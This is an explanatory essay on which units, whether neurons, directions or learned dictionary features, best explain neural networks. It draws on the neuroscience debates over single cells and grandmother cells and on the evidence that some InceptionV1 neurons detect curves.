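# Neurons, Directions and Dictionary Latents as Candidate Basic Units of Neural Networks

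## Neurons, directions and the 2020 claim that features are the basic unit

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a trained neural network computes by examining its internal parts. A network computes with millions or billions of numbers set by a training procedure, and no person wrote down the steps. To explain a network, researchers have to choose which parts to describe, much as a biologist can describe an animal by its organs, cells or molecules. They have proposed single neurons, patterns across many neurons, entries in a "dictionary" that a second network learns, and pieces of the network's stored numbers. Researchers use the word "feature" for several of these units.

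Researchers have to choose a basic unit early in a study, and a bad choice can waste much of their work. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) points out that studying individual neurons will reveal little if the network encodes its information in combinations of neurons. *Zoom In*, an essay that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI published in March 2020, did much to establish the term "feature". It claimed that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and that they correspond to directions.

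### Layers, neurons and directions

A neural network is made up of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and produces a new list for the next layer. The list a layer produces for one input is its activation vector. A neuron is one position in that list, and its activation is the number at that position. The network computes this number by multiplying each incoming number by a fixed number called a weight, adding up the products, and applying a simple nonlinear function to the sum. Without the nonlinear function, a stack of layers could compute only what a single layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. In many image networks, the nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

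Training sets the weights, which stay the same for every input, while the activations change with each image or sentence. In the 2021 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah compared neurons to the variables in a computer program and weights to its code.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and their activations for some picture are 3 and 4. The activation vector is (3, 4), a point three steps to the right and four steps up. A direction is a weighted combination of the layer's neurons, for instance 0.6 of the first and 0.8 of the second. The reading along this direction is the weighted sum of the activations, 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Each neuron is also a direction. The first is (1, 0), and the reading along it is 3.

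Directions matter because a network might store a property of the picture in a combination of neurons instead of in one neuron. Suppose that the reading along (0.6, 0.8) gives the strength of a curve in the picture, and the reading along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) gives the amount of fur. The first picture, with activations 3 and 4, then has a curve of strength 5 and no fur. A second picture with the same curve and fur of strength 2 produces activations 4.6 and 2.8. Both neurons' activations have changed although the curve has not, while the readings along the two directions are 5 and 2, the correct strengths of the curve and the fur. Directions would therefore be better units than neurons in this invented network, though neurons would work well in a network where each property had its own neuron.

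### An image classifier and a language model

Most of the early evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier that *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced as GoogLeNet. It has 22 layers with weights and was trained on about 1.2 million photographs to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Seven networks together, using 144 crops of each picture, won that year's ImageNet competition with an error rate of 6.67%, the share of pictures whose true category was not among the five best guesses. A single network with one crop per picture had an error rate of 10.07%.

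InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same weights at every position in an image. Each neuron is therefore a detector that the network slides across the image, and researchers count it once. The layer Szegedy and colleagues labelled 3b, for example, has 480 neurons, and the network applies each one on a 28 by 28 grid of positions. Distill, the online journal that published the OpenAI team's essay, estimated that the whole network has around 10,000 unique neurons and judged that a group effort could go through them all.

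The later evidence comes mostly from transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes an activation vector for each token at every stage, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from one token to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part, which processes each token separately and has neurons of the kind described above. Both parts add their results to a running sum called the residual stream (*Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, 2026), which has directions but no neurons of its own.

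### The wording of the claim

Olah and colleagues made three claims. The first was that "features are the fundamental unit of neural networks", that they "correspond to directions", and that researchers can study and understand them rigorously. The second was that weights connect features into "circuits", small subgraphs that carry out a recognisable computation. The third was that similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. Their examples of features included detectors for edges and curves in early layers, and for floppy ears and wheels in later ones.

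The essay's glossary defines a feature as "a scalar function of the input", a rule that returns a single number for each input. The reading of 5 in the example above is the value of one such function for one picture. On its own, this definition is broad enough to include the average brightness of a photograph, whether or not any part of a network computes it. The glossary entry narrows the term by adding that in the essay a network's features are directions, and often simply individual neurons. A separate entry reserves "meaningful feature" for one that responds to a property of the input that a person can put into words, such as the presence of a curve. The team thus claimed to have found that features are typically meaningful, rather than making this part of the definition.

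This wording leaves open which directions count as features, and much of the later dispute is about that question. A layer with two neurons has infinitely many directions, one for every angle in the plane. If every direction counted as a feature, no one could list a layer's features. A useful unit therefore requires a rule that selects some directions and excludes the rest. Counting only the directions of individual neurons is one such rule, but the 2020 essay did not supply a general rule for finding the other directions that matter.

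Olah and colleagues called all three claims speculative and meant them both as empirical claims about what networks are like and as normative claims about how it is useful to understand them. If much of a network's computation does not break down into features, the empirical claim about features is false, but looking for features might still be the most productive research approach.

Zoom In also acknowledged that the field was divided. Many researchers thought it nearly trivial that meaningful neurons exist, while others suspected that networks mostly track texture and that earlier reports of meaningful neurons were mistaken. The team answered the sceptics with a few closely studied examples and their impression, from thousands of hours studying individual neurons, that the typical one is understandable. They knew the network unusually well, but the essay gives no count of how many neurons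 they found understandable and how many they did not.

Olah and colleagues took cell theory as their model. Theodor Schwann, one of its founders, made three claims in 1839, as biology textbooks commonly summarize them: the cell is the unit of structure in living things, it is both a distinct entity and a building block of organisms, and cells form much as crystals do. The third was wrong. Robert Remak showed in the 1850s that cells arise when other cells divide, according to the Marine Biological Laboratory's *Theory of Cells as Basic Units of Life*. Olah and colleagues chose the example because of this error, as they saw value in stating a strong version of a belief even if it might turn out false.

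They also mentioned that they could not trace the source of the textbook summary. In *Of atoms, bricks and cells*, the historian Dröscher (2026) has since questioned another part of it, arguing from the original texts that Schwann and his contemporaries rejected the picture of cells as building blocks. On her account, they saw the cell as one level of organisation among several, made of smaller parts but special because it was the smallest thing with the attributes of life. This version may suit neural networks better than the textbook one, because a feature could be a basic unit even if it were divisible, as long as smaller pieces, such as single weights, meant little in isolation.

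### Directions in the wording, neurons in the work

The claim described features as directions, but the work behind it dealt mostly with single neurons. Olah and colleagues wrote that they often found individual neurons most helpful to talk about, and turned to other combinations of neurons chiefly where a neuron was "polysemantic", responding to several unrelated things. Their first worked example was a family of neurons that detect curves. Distill introduced the articles that followed as an attempt to go through InceptionV1 "neuron by neuron". A year later Olah told 80,000 Hours that by features the team "most often (though not always)" meant an individual neuron.

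There were practical reasons for this. A network has a finite list of neurons, and each can be identified by its layer and index. Two researchers who look up neuron 447, a car detector in layer mixed4c of InceptionV1, are looking at the same neuron, and OpenAI ran a public website, Microscope, where anyone could see which images excite a given neuron. An arbitrary direction has no such label until someone has picked it out and published its components.

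The 2020 claim already allowed for directions other than neurons, so researchers who later moved to such directions did not contradict it. They did change the practice, and with it the working definition of a feature. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) still calls the feature the fundamental unit of "neural network representations". That is narrower than the original claim, because a network also contains weights, which are not representations of any input. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* defines features as directions that correspond to interpretable concepts. Under this definition no feature can turn out to be meaningless, and the empirical question becomes how much of a network consists of features.

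Other recent works also broaden the term "feature". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses it for any geometric structure in a network's activations that corresponds to a human concept, which need not be a single direction. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), the word can refer to neurons, linear directions or circuit nodes, and this ambiguity reflects real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

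### Four questions for a candidate unit

Because one name covers so many objects, it helps to ask the same four questions of each: whether the unit has one meaning, whether it has an effect of its own, whether all the units together account for the network, and whether another run would recover the same ones. A candidate can do well on one question and badly on another.

Olah and colleagues called a unit "pure" if it has one meaning, the opposite of polysemantic. Researchers usually test for this by collecting the inputs that activate a unit strongly and checking whether they have something in common. The test can miss a rare second meaning, and the 2020 team acknowledged that this was possible even for its own best cases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines a polysemantic neuron more strictly. Two distinct concepts must each activate the neuron strongly, and changing those activations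 must alter the model's behaviour on both.

That second condition is already part of the question about effects. A unit can track a property even if the rest of the network doesn't use that unit. To test whether it does, researchers remove the unit's activation (an ablation) or increase it, and check whether the output changes as the unit's supposed meaning predicts. The effect also has to come from the unit itself. If a hundred other units change along with it, the experiment shows the effect of the group.

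Accounting for the whole network is much harder. In 2021 Olah said that the largest circuit his team had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, mostly weights, when the largest language models had hundreds of billions. A set of units can also cover everything and still be the wrong set, so completeness alone is not enough to choose between sets. In the example with two neurons, the activations 4.6 and 2.8 describe the layer completely, but so do the readings 5 and 2 along the slanted directions, which determine the activations exactly.

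Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, measured this tension in three language models. They scored candidate units on fidelity, meaning how well the units rebuild the activations, and on what they call stability, meaning how easily one can tell the units and their combinations apart. Neurons had high fidelity, as expected since the activations are lists of neuron values, but low stability. Directions from learned dictionaries were generally easier to tell apart but lost information. On Wikipedia text, a published dictionary of about 65,000 directions for the smallest model captured about 76% of the variance in the activations, averaged over six layers.

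Whether another run would recover the same units is a separate matter from stability in that sense. It bears on whether the units belong to the thing under study or to the accident of how someone obtained them. One version of the question concerns the network: train a second one from a different random starting point and see whether similar units appear. This is close to the third claim of 2020, for which Olah and colleagues had only what they called anecdotal evidence, mainly that curve detectors and one other low-level type turned up in four different image networks. (The seven networks behind the 2014 competition result would have made a weak test, because Szegedy and colleagues had, by an oversight, started them all from the same initial weights.)

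The other version arises only for units that a researcher has to extract. Retraining a dictionary on the same network may produce different features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) argues that such features do not give a unique breakdown of the network's activity, which leaves them underdetermined as explanations. Neurons avoid this difficulty because everyone who examines the same network finds the same ones.

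## The single-neuron doctrine in neuroscience and the grandmother cell

Neuroscientists had argued for nearly fifty years over whether to explain the brain in terms of single neurons when Olah and colleagues took up a similar question about artificial networks. A biological neuron sends brief electrical pulses (spikes) to other cells, and its firing rate roughly corresponds to activation in an artificial network. The term "neuron doctrine" refers to two claims about these cells, and the evidence for one does little to support the other.

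### Two neuron doctrines

The older claim, that the nervous system is made of separate cells, is anatomical. In 1873 Camillo Golgi invented a silver stain that made whole nerve cells visible under a microscope, and he concluded that the nervous system was one continuous web. Santiago Ramón y Cajal used the same stain and reported in 1888 that nerve cells in bird brains were separate. The two men still disagreed when they shared the Nobel Prize in 1906. Electron microscopy confirmed Cajal's view in the 1950s.

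Cajal's doctrine identifies the parts of the nervous system but leaves open whether the activity of one part means anything by itself. Similarly, a text consists of letters, but a single letter usually means nothing. The anatomical doctrine is true of artificial networks by design, since engineers build them out of separate neurons.

The functional claim came from the British vision scientist Horace Barlow, in a 1972 paper titled *Single Units and Sensation*. The Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reprints the five "speculative dogmas" of its abstract, which amount to the following:

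1. To understand the nervous system, researchers should study how cells interact, and not anything larger or smaller, because behaviour depends on the pattern of those interactions.
2. The sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as it can with as few active neurons as possible.
3. Experience and development both match a sensory neuron's "trigger feature", the pattern that makes it fire, to patterns that recur in what the animal senses.
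4. Perception corresponds to the activity of a few out of a very large number of high-level neurons, each of which stands for something about as complex as what a word names.
5. The faster such a neuron fires, the more certain it is that its trigger feature is present.

Barlow's comparison of high-level cells with words is the boldest part of his proposal. If he was right, a researcher could learn what an animal perceives by listing the few high-level cells that are firing and looking up the meaning of each. His claim that a high firing rate signals certainty that a feature is present is also open to question, since the rate could instead signal how strong the feature is. A faint but unmistakable curve would distinguish the two interpretations, because the cell should fire at a high rate only if the rate signals certainty.

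David Marr objected to Barlow's starting point in an imagined conversation at the end of his book *Vision*. Marr agreed that nothing else in the brain looks at what the cells are doing, so perception must correspond to their activity. But he thought that describing the cells leaves out what he called the computational theory, an account of the problem the system solves. A complete list of trigger features would not explain why an animal needs those features to see.

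### Detectors in the frog and the cat

Barlow's doctrine grew out of recordings that he and others made from animals' visual systems. In work published in 1953, he recorded from ganglion cells in the frog's retina, whose fibres carry the eye's output to the brain, and measured how their sensitivity changed with the size of a spot of light. Sensitivity fell once the spot spread into a surrounding region that inhibited the cell. Some cells responded best to a small moving object, and Barlow suggested that these were "fly detectors" that made the frog snap at its prey.

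Barlow told Husbands, in *An Interview with Horace Barlow*, that the idea of "fly detectors" came partly from the ethologists Lorenz and Tinbergen, who had explained simple animal reactions by crude discriminations early in the sensory pathways. He admitted that he had not seen how to take the idea further. One test would have been to look for differently tuned cells in toads, which hunt slower prey such as worms, but the amount of work put him off. The label therefore rested on which stimulus the cells responded to most strongly and a plausible account of what the frog used them for.

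In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues at MIT reported that the frog has five classes of ganglion cell, each responding to a different pattern in space and time. Barlow recalled in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons* (1969) that neither he nor Keffer Hartline, who had also recorded from the frog's retina, believed much of this at first.

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found more elaborate detectors in the visual cortex of the cat. They showed the animal still and moving shapes while they advanced a fine tungsten electrode through the tissue, which let them detect cells that would have stayed silent without a stimulus (Hubel and Wiesel, 1962). The cells they called simple responded to a bar or edge at one angle in one place, while complex cells responded to the same angle over a range of places. They proposed that a complex cell responds over this range because it takes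 its input from several simple cells.

At each stage, cells became more selective for shape and less sensitive to position. If the trend continued, a cell somewhere in the brain might respond to one object wherever and however it appeared. But Hubel and Wiesel wrote in 1965 that the three cortical areas they had studied went only a short way towards accounting for the shapes people see in everyday life.

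### Konorski's gnostic units and Lettvin's joke

In a 1967 book, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed "gnostic" neurons, each responding to a complex thing such as a face, a hand or an emotional expression, and grouped in areas of cortex that he called gnostic fields. According to Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, he combined Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy with two kinds of evidence from brain damage. Monkeys that lost part of the temporal lobe became bad at telling objects apart, and some human patients with local damage lost the ability to recognise one category of thing, such as faces. Konorski predicted that destroying a gnostic field would cause this loss of a single category. Brain imaging later found specialised regions much like the ones he had drawn.

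The term "grandmother cell" originated separately, in a joke that Lettvin told his MIT students around 1969. In the joke, a fictional neurosurgeon named Akakhi Akakhievitch finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, whether in person, in a photograph or in caricature. He removes them all from Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel, and then moves on to grandmother cells. After the surgery, Portnoy can remember the blintzes he used to eat but not who cooked them.

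The grandmother cell began as a joke but soon became an idea to argue against. Barlow criticised it in 1972 without defining it, and Gross found that textbooks mostly use it as a straw man when they introduce the rival view, in which a pattern across many cells represents each object. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers similarly complained in 2009, in a passage that The Brains Blog quotes, that people generally used the term to ridicule the idea that single cells code for complex, meaningful things.

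People ridiculed the version of the idea that was easiest to refute, in which exactly one cell stands for a grandmother and the death of that cell would erase the concept of her. But in Lettvin's story, the surgeon had to remove thousands of cells, and Gross's definition allows many cells with identical responses, so losing one or two need not matter. Barlow similarly thought a percept had too many aspects for one cell, and proposed a small group of "cardinal" cells instead. The name plays on William James's "pontifical" cell of 1890, a single cell to which consciousness was supposed to be attached, since cardinals rank below the pope and there are more of them.

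Gross's laboratory reported around 1970 that some neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex respond selectively to hands and faces. Konorski took these cells as confirmation of his theory. Gross was more cautious, because even the most selective face cells usually also responded, though more weakly, to a variety of other faces, and different cells preferred different aspects of a face. He concluded that a group of such cells might together represent a particular person, such as one's grandmother.

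### Cells that respond to Jennifer Aniston

The best evidence for highly selective cells came from people. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports recordings from eight epilepsy patients whose surgeons had implanted electrodes to find where seizures began. The electrodes reached the hippocampus and neighbouring parts of the medial temporal lobe, which the brain needs to form memories.

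In the experiment's screening session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, including some that the researchers chose after interviewing the patient. The researchers then picked out the pictures that had made a cell fire, and in a later session they showed three to eight different views of the subject of each, along with other pictures. Every picture appeared six times, for one second each time. The patients only had to indicate whether they saw a human face.

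The team recorded 993 units in these later sessions, of which 343 were single cells and the rest were mixed signals from several cells. They counted a unit as responsive if its firing rose more than five standard deviations above its resting level, and 132 units met this threshold. On average, a responsive unit responded to only 2.8% of the pictures. To test whether a unit responded to a person and not just to one particular photograph, the researchers measured how well its firing separated all the pictures of that person from the other pictures, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then compared this score with the scores for 99 randomly chosen sets of pictures. Fifty-one units scored higher than all 99 random sets, with a median score of 0.94. Of these, 38 responded to a person, six to a landmark, five to an animal and two to a food.

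One cell in the left hippocampus fired for all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, averaging nearly five spikes per picture. It did not respond to pictures of her with Brad Pitt and was almost silent otherwise. A cell in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. A third cell responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House. Shared shapes or colours cannot explain a response to a written name, so these cells seem to respond to the person or place the patient thinks is being shown.

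Even so, Quian Quiroga and colleagues gave three reasons for denying that they had found cells coding uniquely for one thing. Some units responded to more than one person or object. The sessions lasted about half an hour, so the researchers could test only a tiny portion of the possible pictures. They also found effective pictures quickly, which suggested that each cell responded to other pictures too.

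A rough calculation supports the last point. Suppose a patient knows 10,000 people, places and things, and each cell responds to exactly one of them. With 47 units in a session and 90 pictures of different subjects, the researchers should find a responsive unit in fewer than half of their sessions. They found about six per session. They had improved their chances by picking subjects that were familiar or had already produced a response, but the gap is large. The same reasoning applies to the number of cells per concept. *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept*, a Scientific American article by the discoverers, argues that finding even one Aniston neuron strongly suggests that there are more.

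Quian Quiroga later called them "concept cells". Nautilus' *Finding the Concept That Is Jennifer Aniston in My Brain* describes the famous Jennifer Aniston cell as responding to Rachel, her character in the series *Friends*. This correction shows how hard it is to tell what a cell represents from a few dozen pictures. Researchers who study an artificial network are not limited to a half-hour session. They can show it a million images and record every neuron, though they can still mislabel what they find.

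The recordings also leave the cells' effects unclear. *Grandmother cells* (2016) argues that such cells do not cause recognition, partly because there are no reported cases of a patient who lost the ability to recognise a single, highly familiar object. This is evidence against a few cells clustered in one place, but much weaker evidence against thousands of cells with the same role scattered through the tissue, because no natural injury would remove all of them and spare the other cells. A more direct difficulty, noted in the 2005 paper, is that patients who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive images. The paper suggests that the cells matter for turning what a person sees into long-term memories, which is a different job from the one Barlow gave his high-level neurons.

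### Bowers against Plaut and McClelland

In 2009 Bowers argued that psychologists had dismissed grandmother cells too quickly. He was responding to supporters of parallel distributed processing, a family of neural network models in psychology, who often claimed that the brain, like their models, stores knowledge in patterns that cannot be read from any single unit. Bowers answered that neurophysiologists kept finding cells whose individual activity was easy to interpret. He compared these cells to the units of "localist" models, in which a unit can stand for one word and still respond weakly to similar words. On this view, a face cell can stand for one face even if it responds weakly to others.

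David Plaut and James McClelland, who had both helped develop the models Bowers criticized, replied in 2010 that his view of distributed representation was too narrow. A distributed code can be sparse, with each unit helping to represent only a few things and each thing involving only a few units. A researcher who samples some cells from such a network will find highly selective ones.

Both sides could therefore accept the same recordings while disagreeing about the weak responses. Bowers considered them a by-product of similarity, while Plaut and McClelland considered them part of the code. Recording alone can't settle this, because the answer depends on whether the rest of the brain uses the weak activity. An experimenter would have to silence a cell's weak responses, leave its strong ones intact, and see whether recognition of the other faces suffered. Barlow moved towards Bowers's view,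 writing in 2009 that grandmother cells exist and that researchers could now record from them reliably.

### Populations as the unit

The rival tradition starts from how many things a group of cells can represent. A hundred cells that are each either on or off can represent a hundred things if each thing has its own cell, or about 10^30 if any pattern of activity can stand for something. But with patterns, a single active cell reveals almost nothing, and two patterns that occur together may be impossible to separate.

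In 1986 Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues gave a well-known demonstration of a population code in the motor cortex. They predicted the direction of a monkey's arm movement from the firing of many cells, each only broadly tuned to direction. A cell fires fastest for movements in its preferred direction and progressively less for directions further away. To combine the cells' activity, the researchers drew an arrow for each cell in its preferred direction, with a length set by how much the cell's firing had changed, and added the arrows together. The sum, called the "population vector", pointed in the direction of the movement.

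A made-up example with four cells shows why one cell isn't enough to identify the direction of an arm movement. The cells prefer right, up, left and down, and each fires at 20 spikes a second on average, and up to 10 more or fewer depending on the movement's direction. For a movement three steps right and four up, their rates are 26, 28, 14 and 12. The cell that prefers up would also fire at 28 for a movement three steps left and four up, so its rate alone can't distinguish the two. The changes from average are +6, +8, −6 and −8. Multiplying each cell's preferred direction by its change and adding the results gives 12 right and 16 up, which is the correct direction. Each cell still has its own meaning, its preferred direction, and the group mainly removes ambiguity.

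Face cells seem to work in a similar way. Rolls, Treves and Tovee measured how much information a group of them carried about which stimulus a monkey was seeing. Each neuron added about 60% of the information it carried alone. They attributed the overlap to using only 20 stimuli, since identifying one of 20 takes at most 4.3 bits and extra cells soon have little left to add. In 2017 Le Chang and Doris Tsao described faces as points in a high-dimensional space and found that each face cell's firing rate tracked a face's position along one axis of that space. About 200 cells together were enough to locate any face. Such a cell responds to many people, and it represents a direction in the space of possible faces.

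Mixed selectivity is harder to reconcile with Barlow's doctrine. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues reported in 2013 that many cells in the monkey's prefrontal cortex respond to combinations of task conditions, such as a certain picture at a certain stage, and not consistently to either condition alone. These cells' responses look messy individually, but they can be useful. For example, if a later cell has to fire when exactly one of two conditions holds, it cannot do so by comparing a threshold with a weighted sum of two cells that each represent one condition. Adding a third cell that fires only when both conditions hold solves the problem, because the later cell can subtract its response.

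Shreya Saxena and John Cunningham argued in 2019 for a "population doctrine", in which the basic unit of computation is a group of neurons rather than a single cell. Becket Ebitz and Benjamin Hayden developed the case for this doctrine in cognitive neuroscience in 2021. The doctrine centers on the state space, which has one axis for each neuron, like the space of an artificial layer's activation vectors. The "coding dimensions" that Ebitz and Hayden discuss are directions in this space, so researchers still have to decide which directions matter. They usually choose the ones that line up with something in their task, such as the animal's decision, and a different task might lead them to choose others.

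### Sparse coding

A sparse code uses a few active cells out of many, which places it between one cell per object and a pattern over all cells. Five active cells out of a hundred can form about 75 million combinations, compared with a hundred objects at one cell each, and each active cell still narrows down what is present. Barlow had proposed using as few active neurons as possible in 1972, and Bruno Olshausen and David Field turned the idea into a procedure in 1996.

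They treated a small patch of a photograph as a sum of basic patterns, each multiplied by a coefficient that gives its strength. If I is the patch, φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the patterns, and a₁, a₂ and so on are the coefficients, the procedure looks for the patterns and coefficients that make this quantity small:

(I − Σ aᵢφᵢ)², summed over the pixels, + λ Σ S(aᵢ)

The left-hand term measures the error in rebuilding the patch from the sum. The function S grows with the size of a coefficient, for example as its absolute value, so the right-hand term penalises codes that use many patterns at once. λ sets the weight of sparseness relative to accuracy. For each patch, the procedure finds the best coefficients and then adjusts the patterns slightly, repeating this over many patches of natural scenes.

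The procedure learned small patterns, each confined to one place and oriented at one angle, although it wasn't designed to look for edges. These patterns resemble the stimuli that Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells prefer. Natural scenes contain many edges, and one edge-shaped pattern can represent a stretch of boundary that would otherwise need several coefficients. A pressure towards sparseness is therefore enough to produce such patterns, but other pressures might produce them too, and the result doesn't establish that the brain learns this way.

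Sparse coding also provided a rule for choosing some patterns out of infinitely many, which the population view lacked. However, the researcher picks λ and the number of patterns, and different choices can give different units. Much later, interpretability researchers used the same approach when they trained sparse autoencoders on the activation vectors of language models.

### What the circuits researchers borrowed

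The circuits work of 2020 drew mostly on the single-cell tradition. Olah and colleagues described three of their tests for curve detectors as classic methods of visual neuroscience: collecting the natural images that excite a neuron, showing it synthetic images, and plotting tuning curves. With synthetic images, the experimenter can change one property, such as the angle of a curve, and hold everything else fixed. A tuning curve plots the neuron's response against that property and so shows how fast the response falls from its peak, which a collection of images that excite the neuron does not.

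The team credited the neuroscientist Brian Wandell with pressing them in 2019 on their failure to use tuning curves and on the importance of families of neurons, in which each member detects the same thing at a different angle. As in the motor cortex example, one neuron's response can be ambiguous. A moderate response from a curve detector could mean a faint curve at its preferred angle or a strong curve at a slightly different one, and its neighbours' responses tell the two apart. The team kept the single neuron as its unit but interpreted each neuron partly by looking at the rest of its family.

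The researchers studying InceptionV1 also hoped that their findings might inform neuroscience. The network contains neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of their field of view and smooth texture on the other, apparently to find the boundaries of objects against a blurred background. Nobody on the team had expected these detectors. Some neuroscientists told the team that they might be worth looking for in brains.

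## The curve detectors of InceptionV1

Ten neurons in InceptionV1's layer mixed3b respond to curves. Olah and colleagues began with these neurons because they fall between edge detectors, which nearly everyone accepted, and detectors for ears or faces, which many researchers doubted. Curves are also easy to draw, and mixed3b is close enough to the input for a researcher to trace its connections back to the pixels. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) report that they expected to study these neurons for a week but spent months on them.

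Each of the ten neurons responds most to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels at one orientation, and its activation falls gradually as the curve turns away from that angle. When Cammarata and colleagues say that these neurons detect curves, they mean that curves, rather than something that accompanies them, make each neuron fire, that it fires for curves of many sizes, colours and textures, that it has no important second function, and that the ten neurons together cover all orientations. Olah and colleagues offered seven arguments for this description, four from the neurons' responses and three from the weights.

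### What makes the neurons fire

The first argument uses feature visualization. A program starts with an image of random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise it. For the curve detectors this always produced curves, even when the researchers added a term that favored varied images. Because the program changes pixels to raise the activation, the method shows that the curve causes the firing. If a neuron responded equally to curves and fur, some of the varied images should have contained fur. The images also contain short lines at right angles to the curve, an effect the team calls "combing" and cannot explain. The spokes of wheels and the marks on clock faces might be responsible, or combing might be a side effect of a convenient way to build the detector.

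Feature visualization finds only the strongest stimuli, so it can miss a second kind of image that activates the neuron weakly. For the second argument, the team therefore sampled pieces of ImageNet photographs across the full range of activations of neuron 3b:379, which fires in 11% of cases. The strongest activations came from curves like the one in the visualization, and weaker ones from curves that were too flat, broken or slightly rotated. Straight lines mostly left the neuron near its threshold, and curves rotated by more than 45 degrees inhibited it most. Nick Cammarata also sorted over 800 images by hand without seeing the activations, and his labels separated cleanly by activation.

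Many of the images that excite 3b:379 most are of clocks, so photographs alone cannot rule out that it detects clocks. To see what in each image excited the neuron, the team calculated how much each neuron in the layer below had contributed to the activation and ran feature visualization on that combination, which produced pictures of curves.

Weak activations are harder to interpret and far more common than strong ones. Counting images would therefore make the neuron look unselective, so the team multiplied each activation by how often it occurs. A neuron that fires at 10 on a hundred images and at 500 on two others gets a total of 1,000 from each group. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the output of 3b:379. The team thinks the rest comes from labelling errors and noisy images that make the neuron misfire, and its visualizations showed faint curves in many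 images that Cammarata had not labelled as curves. This check is weaker than it looks because the neurons that contribute most to 3b:379 are themselves early curve detectors, so a picture made from their contributions would tend to contain curves even if those detectors had misfired too. The evidence that 3b:379 has a single meaning is therefore much better for strong activations than for weak ones.

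The third argument uses synthetic images. Simple drawings of curves raised activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference, and the neurons tolerated a wide range of radii. They responded partly to straight edges at the right angle, which makes sense if a straight line is a curve of infinite radius. They also responded to corners when one side lined up with the curve, and more strongly as the corners became more rounded. However, some barely visible changes in angle or curvature shifted the activation by several standard deviations, so "curve detector" describes the neuron's behaviour only approximately. The method is also limited to shapes that researchers think to draw.

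The fourth argument, joint tuning, concerns the neurons as a group. The team rotated photographs that excited one detector and found that as it stopped firing, the detector for the next orientation started. This is good evidence that the neurons detect rotated versions of the same thing, but the ten detectors are not evenly spaced around the circle. They leave two large gaps, which are partly filled by "double curve detectors", neurons that respond to curves at two different orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later searched the network's early layers for curve detectors with a learned dictionary.

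### How the network builds a curve detector

The other three arguments concern the weights. At each position in the image, a curve detector in mixed3b takes its input from a 5 by 5 patch of positions in the layer below, mixed3a, so it has a 5 by 5 grid of weights for every neuron in mixed3a. InceptionV1 computes the input in two steps, first compressing mixed3a into fewer numbers and then applying 5 by 5 weights to those. The researchers multiply the two sets of weights together to get the grids, which ignores a ReLU between the steps.

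Mixed3a already contains simpler curve detectors. The grid of weights from one of these to a mixed3b detector of the same orientation is strongly positive along an arc and slightly negative or zero around it. The arc has the same shape as the curve that the mixed3b neuron detects, so that neuron fires when the mixed3a neuron detects a piece of curve at each point along the arc.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the early detector has an activation of 2 at five positions. If all five lie on the arc, where the weights are 3, they contribute 5 × 2 × 3 = 30. If they all lie off the arc, where the weights are −1, they contribute −10, which the ReLU turns into zero if there is no other input. The same total early activation can therefore produce a strong response or none, depending on where it occurs.

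Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the arc. This may explain why the curve detectors in mixed3a also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, which the team calls "echoes", while those in mixed3b do not.

The pattern of weights rotates with the orientation of the detector (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020, *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*), so someone who understands the weights of one curve detector understands most of what the other nine do. The fifth argument is that these weights show how the neurons detect curves and give no sign of a second cause of firing. A second meaning would need its own inputs, so researchers can use the weights to rule out possibilities they would miss by looking at a collection of images.

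The weights can rule out alternative explanations only to the extent that someone has read them. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know what many of the smaller weights were for. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) wrote that they usually examined the largest weights and did not know how much of the explanation depended on the long tail of small ones. Interpreting the weights also depends on having correctly identified the neurons in the earlier layer.

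The sixth argument is based on the neurons that take input from the curve detectors. Many of them detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, and their weights combine the curve detectors as one would expect. This is evidence that the network uses the curve detectors as curve detectors, which a collection of images that excite them cannot provide. It does not show how much the final classification depends on the curve detectors.

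For the seventh argument, the researchers set all the weights of a small network by hand, following their account of how the natural one works. *Curve Circuits* (2021), by Cammarata and colleagues, compares the two on synthetic curves and finds that the artificial neurons approximate the natural ones over a range of radii and orientations. This is a demanding test, because a network built on a misunderstanding of an essential step would probably not have worked. But unlike the originals, the hand-made detectors were not robust to colour and texture. The account therefore explains how the network assembles a curve better than how it ignores everything else, and some of the small weights may contribute to the latter.

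### High-low frequency detectors

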